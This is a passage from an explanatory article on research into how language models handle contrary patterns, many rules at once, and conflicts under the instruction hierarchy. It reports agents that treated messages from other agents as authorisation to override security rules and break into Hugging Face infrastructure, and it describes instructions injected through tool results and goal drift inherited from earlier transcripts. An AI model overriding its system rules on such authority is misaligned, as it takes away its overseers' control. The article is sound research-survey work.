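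Eleven of the 13 models complied more often when the replies were varied. To find out why, the researchers ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities in a single word, so it had to read the question but its replies were short and repetitive. In the other, it had to write a few sentences about animals or geography, whatever the question was. GPT-5.2 complied in 17% of trials with the classification instruction and in 79% and 94% with the two topics. For Gemma-3 27B, the figures were 20% for classification and 42% and 40% for the topics. Having to read the question therefore made little difference to these two models. Longer and more varied replies helped them a good deal, though the tests didn't separate the effect of variety from that of length.

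Llama 3.3 did the opposite, complying with the classification instruction in 93% of trials but in only 51% and 73% with the topics. The paper's own figures contradict its description of Llama as near the ceiling in both tests. Most models resist the pattern better when the replies vary, but Llama seems to be weakest then.

### Instructions that agree with training

Only some of the fixed sentences agreed with what the models had learned in training. The instruction might be to reply "I love being helpful" when the transcript was full of "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. Another pair was "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat".

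Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its trained values or with fact in 87% of trials, and those that conflicted with them in 6%. Its overall average implies about 60% for the neutral "USA" instruction, so training seems to have raised compliance with the first group and lowered compliance with the second even more. The gap between the two groups was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but at most 11 for every other model. Whenever the instruction agreed with training, the pattern went against training, so the experiment can't separate a willingness to follow the instruction from a reluctance to continue the pattern.

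The effect is also less dependable than the figure for Opus suggests. When models had to express a like or dislike of being helpful in varied answers, the gap shrank to 1 point for Opus but grew to 48 for GPT-5.2. Kimi K2 followed the disagreeable instruction more often, by 51 points. Across all models, the gap averaged 12 points for fixed replies and 4 for varied ones.

Chen's compaction experiments showed a similar difference between trained-in norms and company rules. Training may also help a norm against revealing a customer's social security number hold against a contrary pattern in the conversation, but the email agent's rule about outsiders is closer to the "USA" example.

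### Reasoning, training and self-prediction

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% with fixed replies and from 4% to 60% with varied ones. GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 64% and from 57% to 92%. (The paper's text gives the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 a crossover at 43 turns, but the tables list that figure for the version without reasoning and show no crossover for the reasoning version.) Reasoning didn't remove the problem. In one trial, Hermes-4 wrote that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU".

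The researchers also compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. After training on example conversations alone, its compliance averaged 4% for both fixed and varied replies. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, raised this to 11% for fixed replies and 22% for varied ones. Most of the benefit came early in the conversation. With varied replies, compliance after one contrary turn rose from 30% to 94%, but the crossover only moved from one turn to three. A last stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, brought no further improvement. This is one model, and its developers weren't specifically training for this conflict, so the result doesn't set a limit on what training could achieve.

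Models were poor at predicting whether they would resist the pattern. When asked just before the final question whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern, they were right 83.5% of the time with fixed replies. Predicting the pattern every time would have been right about 73% of the time, because they followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials and did so in 93%.

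Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did next. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. An engineer who stops the email agent to ask whether it will follow its rule may therefore get a wrong answer and change what the agent does.

### Copying

One explanation is that models copy what came next the last time similar text appeared in the context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identified attention heads that do this, called induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries a record of B. At the second B, an induction head attends to the position with that record and makes its token, C, more likely to come next.

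In the transcripts with "USA" and "EU", the marker that opens each assistant turn is always followed by "EU", so when the marker appears again, the model can copy the same token from any earlier turn. This is consistent with the weakness of most models when replies are fixed, and with the similar results for one-word classifications. Translations of different questions don't all begin with the same token, so they give the model less to copy literally.

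*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some attention heads copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens, and that these heads matter for tasks such as translation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from heads that represent the task the examples share. A transcript of French translations could therefore make another French reply more likely even when no two replies share a word.

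Models differ in how often they follow the pattern of earlier answers instead of doing the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave two OLMo models examples whose answers happened to follow a simple pattern, then a question whose correct answer broke it. On a letter-counting task, the 7-billion-parameter model scored near zero throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model did the actual task more often, but could suddenly return to the pattern as training continued.

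### Inference about the speaker

The other explanation is that the model treats the transcript as evidence about who is talking and what the user wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They're unsure how complete this account is. If it's roughly right, repeated French answers in a transcript are evidence that this assistant answers in French, which makes another French answer more likely, whatever the first message requested.

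As an invented example, suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 that the next reply will follow the instruction, and each turn that goes against the instruction divides those odds by 3. Five such turns would be enough to make the next reply more likely to break the instruction than follow it.

| Contrary turns | Odds for the instruction | Probability of following it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
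| 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.41 to 1 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |

At the fifth turn, the model becomes more likely to follow the conversation's pattern than the instruction. The first two turns that contradict the instruction hardly change the model's behaviour, so someone who tested only short conversations would think the model followed it reliably.

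Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a curve of this kind to real behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions as, for instance, a narcissist would, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. Their formula for the odds of matching the examples is

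ln(odds) = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The odds become even at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The invented case has b = −ln 99, γ = ln 3 and α = 0, which gives N* ≈ 4.2. With α = 0.3, N* would be about 7.7 and the reversal would not come until the eighth turn. Dividing by 3 every time is a simplification, since in real models each example tends to have less effect than the one before.

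The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, but this doesn't show that the model was inferring rather than copying. Softmax turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, so the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores. If each copied "EU" added ln 3, or about 1.1, to that token's score, copying would produce the same table. The experiments also contained no contrary instruction, so the resistance came from training alone.

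Other results distinguish the two explanations better. Inference more naturally explains the effect of trained values, because "I hate being helpful" is an unlikely thing for the Assistant to say, while literal copying doesn't depend on meaning. Inference also matches some of Hermes's written reasoning. After 43 French replies, Hermes reasoned that the user must have meant French and asked for Russian by mistake. In another trial, it reasoned that the assistant was probably programmed to avoid negative statements, and so answered "I love being helpful" when told to say the opposite. But fifty French replies seem to be just as good evidence about the speaker as fifty repetitions of "EU", so inference doesn't explain why most models resist the French ones longer, and neither account explains Llama's results.

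Camassa and Shiller came close to directly testing whether models infer how to behave from the transcript. They warned six models that the earlier answers were not their own. A model that makes this inference should discount those answers after the warning. Compliance rose in five models, by 40 percentage points in Gemma-3 12B, but fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3. But the warning ended by repeating the instruction, so the repetition may explain the gains.

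If models are drawing inferences, they don't always weigh an instruction sensibly against examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested six models on predicting the next number in a series after a few examples. The prompt also included a statement about the average that was as informative as about 35 further examples. None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of that benefit. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B used the statement about as well as the ideal calculation. This may partly explain why reasoning also helps models follow a rule despite a contrary pattern, although a rule is an order and the statement about the average only gave information. A user who lets twenty French replies pass may well be happy with French, but twenty emails to outsiders aren't permitted just because the employer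 hasn't noticed them yet.

### Prewritten turns and real slips

In these transcripts the assistant breaks the instruction in every reply, and the user never objects. Real agents usually comply on some turns and slip on others, as McMillan's coding agents did. In the invented example, if each compliant reply multiplied the odds by 3, an agent that slipped once every four turns would become more likely to follow its rule. But obeying a prohibition, such as the ban on bullet points, leaves little evidence in the transcript, so the email agent's compliant messages may do little to offset its slips.

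A model that consistently follows its instructions doesn't build up a contrary pattern of its own, but it can inherit one from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt telling them to maximise profit and a stream of messages urging them to cut emissions instead. On their own, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When they took over a transcript in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. The inherited history came from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it matters for any product in which one model continues another's work.

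A model's own earlier actions can also outweigh a new instruction. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the agent's earlier actions in the context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been swayed by another model's transcript.

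Models process their own replies differently from another model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own replies than when reading another model's. Prewritten turns may therefore be imperfect substitutes for turns the model wrote itself, but we can't tell from this greater confidence whether a model would copy its own mistakes more or less readily.

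*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) studied real mistakes by models that answer questions about videos. It measured how often they repeated an earlier answer after a new clue had ruled it out. The 14 open models did so 29% to 65% of the time, and four leading commercial models 15% to 29%. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers didn't help; its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

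Removing the old replies may work better than telling a model to disregard them. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, new answers were often as good as or better than those given with the full conversation, though the study measured general quality, not compliance with rules. In Robinette and colleagues' experiments, repeating the rule helped Gemma2 much more than correcting a bad reply did, so an operator who clears a bad pattern from the transcript should also restate the rule.

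## How many rules a model can keep at once

A model can follow every rule in its prompt nearly all the time and still break at least one of them in most of its outputs. Suppose a prompt contains 100 rules and the model follows each one 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The probability that it follows all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so 63% of its outputs break something. The table gives the share of outputs that follow every rule, for three compliance rates.

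| Compliance rate for each rule | 5 rules | 12 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

An agent's instructions can realistically contain twelve rules. In the benchmark *AGENTIF* (2025), they average 1,723 words and about 12 rules. The best model followed every rule in fewer than 30% of cases, according to *Instruction Capacity*, a literature review by Kutomanov (2026). If a model followed each of 12 rules 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of them about 28% of the time.

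### When rules don't fail independently

If a model follows each of 100 rules in 99% of outputs, it will follow all of them in 99% of outputs if the failures always occur together, and in none if every failure falls in a different output. At 99.9% per rule, the worst case is 90%, almost the same as if the failures were independent. When failures are rare enough, assuming independence can greatly underestimate how often the model follows every rule, but can only slightly overestimate it.

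In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 rules for a short text and checked each rule with a program. The correlation between two rules' failures averaged 0.07, where 0 means no association, and Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. The uncommon exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences often also broke the rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

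An operator can't reliably estimate how often a model will follow every rule by multiplying published averages. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight in 5.7% of responses, but multiplying eight rates of 41% together gives less than 0.1%. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy sets of rules with hard ones, so a minority of these combinations probably account for most of the responses that followed all eight. Some responses also failed as a whole because the model refused the task, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did in about half of their failures on achievable tasks.

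Rules can also conflict, which makes a model less likely to follow all of them than the calculation predicts. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a rule to answer in JSON, a rigid data format, conflicted with other rules most often. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* attributes part of the usual decline to tension between rules, which grows as a prompt gets longer.

The compliance rate for each rule also tends to fall as the number of rules rises. Averaged over Vasileva's models, it was about

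72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

for k rules. An operator who tests each rule separately and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how often the model follows the whole set.

### Hundreds of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. The model has to write a business report, and each rule requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The researchers tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, with five runs at each length. The table shows the average share of required words that six models included in their reports.

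| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Shape of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% | Threshold |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% | Threshold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95% | 73% | 53% | Linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 49% | Linear |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49% | 22% | 15% | Exponential |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27% | 9% | 7% | Exponential |

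In a threshold decline, the model includes nearly every word up to some number and then gets worse quickly. A linear decline is steady, while an exponential one is steep at first and then levels off at a low rate. A test with ten rules would barely have distinguished these models.

Even when a model includes nearly all the required words, few of its reports contain every one. Gemini included 98.4% of 100 required words on average, but if its omissions were independent, only about 20% of its reports would have contained all 100.

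Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested whether order mattered by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was generally highest with lists of around 150 to 200 words, where models most favoured the earlier words. Beyond 300 it mostly fell to between 1 and 1.5, as models began to miss words throughout the list. The researchers call the bias universal, but their table shows several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, doing better with later words in lists of 100. Those models made few errors at that length, so the ratios are unreliable. Vasileva found almost no effect of order among up to 12 rules. Putting the most important rules first may help with a very long list but will probably make little difference with a short one.

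Part of the decline may be due to how short the reports were. With 500 required words, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. A model can miss words because it loses track of them or because it writes too little to fit them in, and the test doesn't separate the two.

Models have become much better at this task, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 article by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. Arize first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. It estimates that leading models start to drop words at around 2,000, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier.

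The models varied widely around that figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Apart from one dip, GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, which still left about 50 words missing from each report.

Some failures were mostly unrelated to losing track of rules. Claude often refused the task until Arize removed words that might have looked dangerous in combination. Above 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. At very high counts, GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that the report was impractical and stopped. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, so the exact break points are uncertain, but the difference between 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be noise.

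### What keywords leave out

Arize infers that operators can now write very long instruction files, while acknowledging that the test only measures whether models include named items. Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time when its only rule was to include certain keywords, 73% when it had to write a set number of sentences, and 62% with a rule on how often a specific character appeared. A keyword rule also contains the text the model has to produce, and the model can satisfy it once, anywhere in the report, and then ignore it. Some of the words, such as "revenue", would probably appear in a business report without any rule.

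The email agent's rule about outsiders requires three things that a list of keywords doesn't test. The agent has to notice when the rule applies, work out whether the recipient is an outsider, and hold back every time.

Vasileva's experiment, which included several of the models that Arize tested, shows how much the kind of rule matters. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six rules, and most of the others at two or three. Many of Vasileva's rules are puzzles, such as avoiding a common letter or making each sentence longer than the last, so seven isn't a general limit either. Rules that required keeping track of something throughout the text were the hardest to combine with others. Models wrote the right number of paragraphs every time when that was the only rule, but only 40% of the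 time over the whole experiment. For mandatory words, the rates were 98% and 80%.

How many rules a model can keep at once seems to depend on the kind of rule. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace particular words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word, and estimated that it could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. On IFScale, the same model included only 66% of the required words when there were 50.

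Vasileva also tested three ways of raising the number of rules a model could follow at once, each on three models. Having the model plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, gained at most a rule or two. If the five attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen by over 50 percentage points at the most favourable number of rules. The largest gain was about 22 to 24 points, because a model tended to fail the same task repeatedly. A larger output allowance helped some models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from three rules to five, so part of that model's apparent limit came from running out of space.

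### A rule alongside a demanding task

A model usually has to follow its rules while doing a difficult task. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. Mittal looked for something similar in language models. Each of 90 prompts asked for a piece of writing that followed a formatting rule, and Mittal added another task, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise.

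The three models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of responses with no added task and in 67% to 72% with five arithmetic problems. Mittal suggests that compliance fell most for rules about the ending because the model has to write hundreds of tokens about something else before adding a closing phrase, whereas a ban on commas applies at every token.

Some of these failures look more like ambiguity than forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly, but the checker counted a violation because the summary came after it. A careful person might also have thought the rule covered only the song. Of 187 failures that Mittal read, 44 had the required ending in the middle of the response. An operator can prevent this kind of failure by stating whether a rule applies to one part of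 the response or to all of it.

Mittal's main test of reminders also dropped the original piece of writing, so a separate experiment in the same study gives a better idea of a reminder's effect alone. It used one to five rules and added only a closing sentence telling the model to follow all of them. Average compliance with the whole set rose by 6 points for o4-mini and by about 2 for each of the other two models. The effect varied widely between conditions, and compliance fell in some of them, though each condition had only ten prompts.

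Extra rules and a harder task can together reduce compliance more than either does alone. With five rules, o4-mini followed all of them in 55% of responses when it had no arithmetic to do and in 33% when it had three arithmetic problems. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at 65%.

Following a rule can also make the model worse at the task. In Mittal's tests, a formatting rule lowered accuracy on single problems by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Mittal also reports a much larger drop in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. An operator who adds style rules to an agent doing exacting work should therefore measure the quality of the work as well as compliance.

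### Count and length

More rules make a longer prompt, so a decline could come from either the number of rules or the amount of text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated these effects for a related task. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items in one prompt and asked for a combined answer, such as how many film reviews were positive. They used only items that every model had handled correctly when given one at a time.

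As the number of items grew, success rates fell slowly at first and then sharply. With 2,000 items, every model was right less than 20% of the time. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 tokens to 326, hardly changed success rates, although this test left out the most expensive models. Across the experiments, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

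Compounding errors explain some of this. An answer counted only if the total was exactly right, and a model that judges each item correctly 99.5% of the time would judge 200 items without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. Success would fall as the number of items grew even if no item became harder to judge. The padding was also easy to ignore because a label marked it as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that length might have a stronger effect in extremely long prompts.

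Their task applies one instruction to many items, whereas an operator's prompt applies many rules to one output. An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov describes, is somewhat closer to the operator's case. A model read a stream of updates to labelled values and had to give the latest value for every label. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two labels but less than 5% of the time with 46. McMillan's coding agents followed their one marker rule about as often in a 500-line file as in a short one. Within these ranges, the amount a model has to keep track of seems to matter more than the length of the text.

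The number of rules in the prompt may also matter less than how often they apply. When Kutomanov made every word in the text subject to a replacement rule, GPT-4o mini's capacity fell by half, to 18 or 19 rules. If a staff handbook contains 100 rules but only three apply to a particular email, the compounding calculation for that email involves three rules, provided the agent picks out the right ones.

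## Which instruction prevails when two conflict

Suppose an employee asks the email agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but the operator's system prompt prohibits email to outsiders. The usual way to choose between these instructions is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by authority. The agent should follow an instruction from a lower-ranked source only if it doesn't conflict with one from a higher-ranked source.

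### Active instructions

Kariyappa and Suh rank the system prompt first, then the user, then earlier conversation, then tool results. If I(C) is the set of all instructions in a context C, the active instructions are

A(C) = I(C) \ {i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) outranks i and conflicts with i},

where the backslash means "leaving out". Two instructions conflict if following one would violate the other. They also conflict if a lower-ranked source asks for something outside what a higher-ranked source has authorised. In the example, the request to send the contract to the lawyer drops out, while the employee's other instructions, such as keeping emails short, stay active.

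The context determines which instructions belong to I(C). Kariyappa and Suh divide each message into an instruction component, which is what the model is expected to do, and a data component, which is content to work with. In their example, an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. The email has an instruction component only if the user wants it answered. That component has the low rank of a tool result, so the system prompt's prohibition overrides it. Developers can't solve the problem by treating every tool result as pure data, because an agent that never acted on the contents of an email couldn't answer one.

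Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy by the replies it permits. They start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and work down through the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the i-th source would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the system message prohibits email to outsiders, the developer's message requires emailing every report to an outside auditor, and the user asks the agent not to email this report to anyone. Kariyappa and Suh's formula makes the user's instruction inactive because it conflicts with the developer's, even though the system message has already overridden the developer's. Guo and colleagues' formula first excludes the developer's instruction and then applies the user's, which seems more sensible. Neither formula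 determines which of two conflicting instructions from the same source prevails.

### The published rankings

OpenAI ranks its own policies on the same scale as developers' and users' instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that developers and users cannot override hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Other policies are defaults with less authority. For example, if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so despite a default policy against abuse. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

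The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but this order isn't strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, for example, but can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information to consider when deciding how to carry out what operators and users want.

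Mistakes about which instruction takes priority can have serious consequences. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point to an incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents treated messages from other agents as authorisation to override security rules in their system messages.

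### Teaching the ranking

According to Guo and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 with three levels (system, user and tool) and trained a model to follow it. OpenAI later added a level for developer messages between system and user.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about the ranking of instructions before answering. They used 7,192 pairs of system prompts and user messages. Each system prompt set a rule that a program could check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. In half of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with the rule. For example, it added a line asking for no special formatting to a request for a meal plan. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers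 and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the answer satisfied the system prompt's rule.

The table shows scores on the conflict tasks of IHEval, a separate benchmark. The hint is a system prompt that instructs the model to think about how the two messages relate and to give the system prompt precedence.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
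|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training helped the four smaller models much more than the hint did. For Qwen3.6, the hint alone added 20 points and training only another 1.5, so this newer model could mostly apply the ranking once a prompt stated it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B random scores in training, it did no better on IHEval, which suggests that the gains came from rewarding the right behaviour rather than from extra training in general. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose.

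The training also carried over to safety rules, although none of the training examples concerned safety. When the system prompt listed safety rules, the trained models generally resisted harmful requests better than the untrained ones. Phi-4 was a partial exception, because on one of the tests its trained version complied with such requests more often than the untrained one.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a commercial model, with reinforcement learning. They used rules that were easy to follow, such as including a particular word, so that failures would come from the conflict and not the difficulty of the task. During training, another model wrote conflicting messages and revised them based on how the current version of GPT-5-Mini responded. Average performance across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Performance rose from 83% to 95% on a set of conflicts between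 developers and users, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages.

A model could earn high scores in such training by refusing anything that looks like a forbidden request. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted refusals as failures. The trained model handled all the harmless test requests correctly, up from 79% before training, and its score on a similar test from another source hardly changed. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

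Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. They argue that earlier training sets lacked an important kind of conflict, the kind between two goals. Two existing sets, one of them Guo and colleagues', contained only conflicts between constraints and between a constraint and a goal. The researchers therefore built 9,544 examples in which the system prompt and the user's message each instruct the model to process the other. In one, the system prompt instructs the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message instructs it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response puts the user's message in tags without carrying it out.

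The researchers measured conflict resistance, which is performance on a task with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. Across four benchmarks, training on these exercises raised conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Adding the exercises to part of an existing training set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points over that set alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

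Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues say their training teaches the model to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked one as its input. This works better for summarising an email than for replying to one, because to reply, the agent has to act on what the email asks unless something forbids it. The training examples included no cases in which the model should follow both instructions. In a few tests, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, and the researchers interpret this as over-defence. They conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts.

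### Formal rank, habits and cues of authority

Models from 2024 often ignored which instruction ranked higher, even in trivial conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six of these models everyday writing tasks in which the system prompt and the user's message set contradictory rules, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They tested six pairs of rules, each with either rule in the system prompt. The table shows how often a model followed a rule given alone, and how often it followed only the system prompt's rule when the two conflicted.

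| Model | Rule alone | Conflict | System prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" | System prompt labels and ranks both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 43% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% | 71% |

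Labelling the two rules and stating which one takes precedence helped every model comply. Compliance was higher still, between 52% and 81%, when the statement came in the user's message. The models were therefore responding more to the explicit ranking than to the authority of the message that contained it.

In some conflicts, models followed the rule that matched their habits. When Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, all six models favoured lower case over capitals, longer texts over very short ones when the rules set a number of sentences, and leaving keywords out over including them. The models mentioned a conflict in only 0.1% to 20% of replies. When GPT-4o mentioned one, it almost never followed the user's rule alone, but about half of the time it followed neither rule.

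Geng and colleagues also tested social cues by putting both rules in one user message and attributing them to a chief executive and an intern, a *Nature* paper and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. Among replies that satisfied exactly one rule, GPT-4o-mini followed the chief executive 70% of the time, compared with 48% for the system prompt in the earlier test. The figures were 54% and 14% for Qwen, and 32% and 24% for Claude. The three models followed the expert majority between 62% and 78% of the time. The researchers conclude that social authority influences models more than the formal roles do.

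The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. The researchers balanced the order of the rules and who issued each one, so a model that ignored the job titles would still follow the chief executive about half the time. By that standard, the titles had little effect on Qwen and the opposite of the expected effect on Claude, while expert consensus had a clear effect on all three models. In the test of formal roles, the system prompt's rule always came first and the user's rule came in the same message as the task, so the system prompt's low scores could be partly due to position.

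### Users over tool results

Newer models follow the higher-ranked instruction much more often, but not equally at every level. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt prohibited. In others, a tool result contained an instruction the user hadn't authorised, such as to reply in another language. The table gives compliance with the higher-ranked source for six of the models and the average for all 32 configurations.

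| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.83, so a model that favours the system prompt over the user will usually also favour the user over tool results, though Grok is an exception. An operator who has checked only that users can't override the system prompt doesn't know how the agent will handle an instruction in an incoming email.

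Compliance also depended on what the higher-ranked instruction required. When the conflict came from a tool result, models protected information from disclosure 80% of the time but kept to the expected reply format only 50% of the time. When it came from the user, they followed a ban on one specific tool in about 90% of cases and a ban on all tools in 53%. For the email agent, a ban on a specific action may therefore be more reliable than a blanket ban.

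McCauley and colleagues also tried stronger wording. When the system prompt told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance in a matched set of direct conflicts with users rose from 78% to 93%. When the system prompt also prescribed the exact refusal to give, compliance was only 85%, but to comply the model then had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule. A detailed warning about untrusted tool results raised compliance in the other kind of conflict from 63% to 76%. The benefit ranged from 58 points for Grok 4.20 to almost nothing for Qwen 3 235B.

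### Position, role and label

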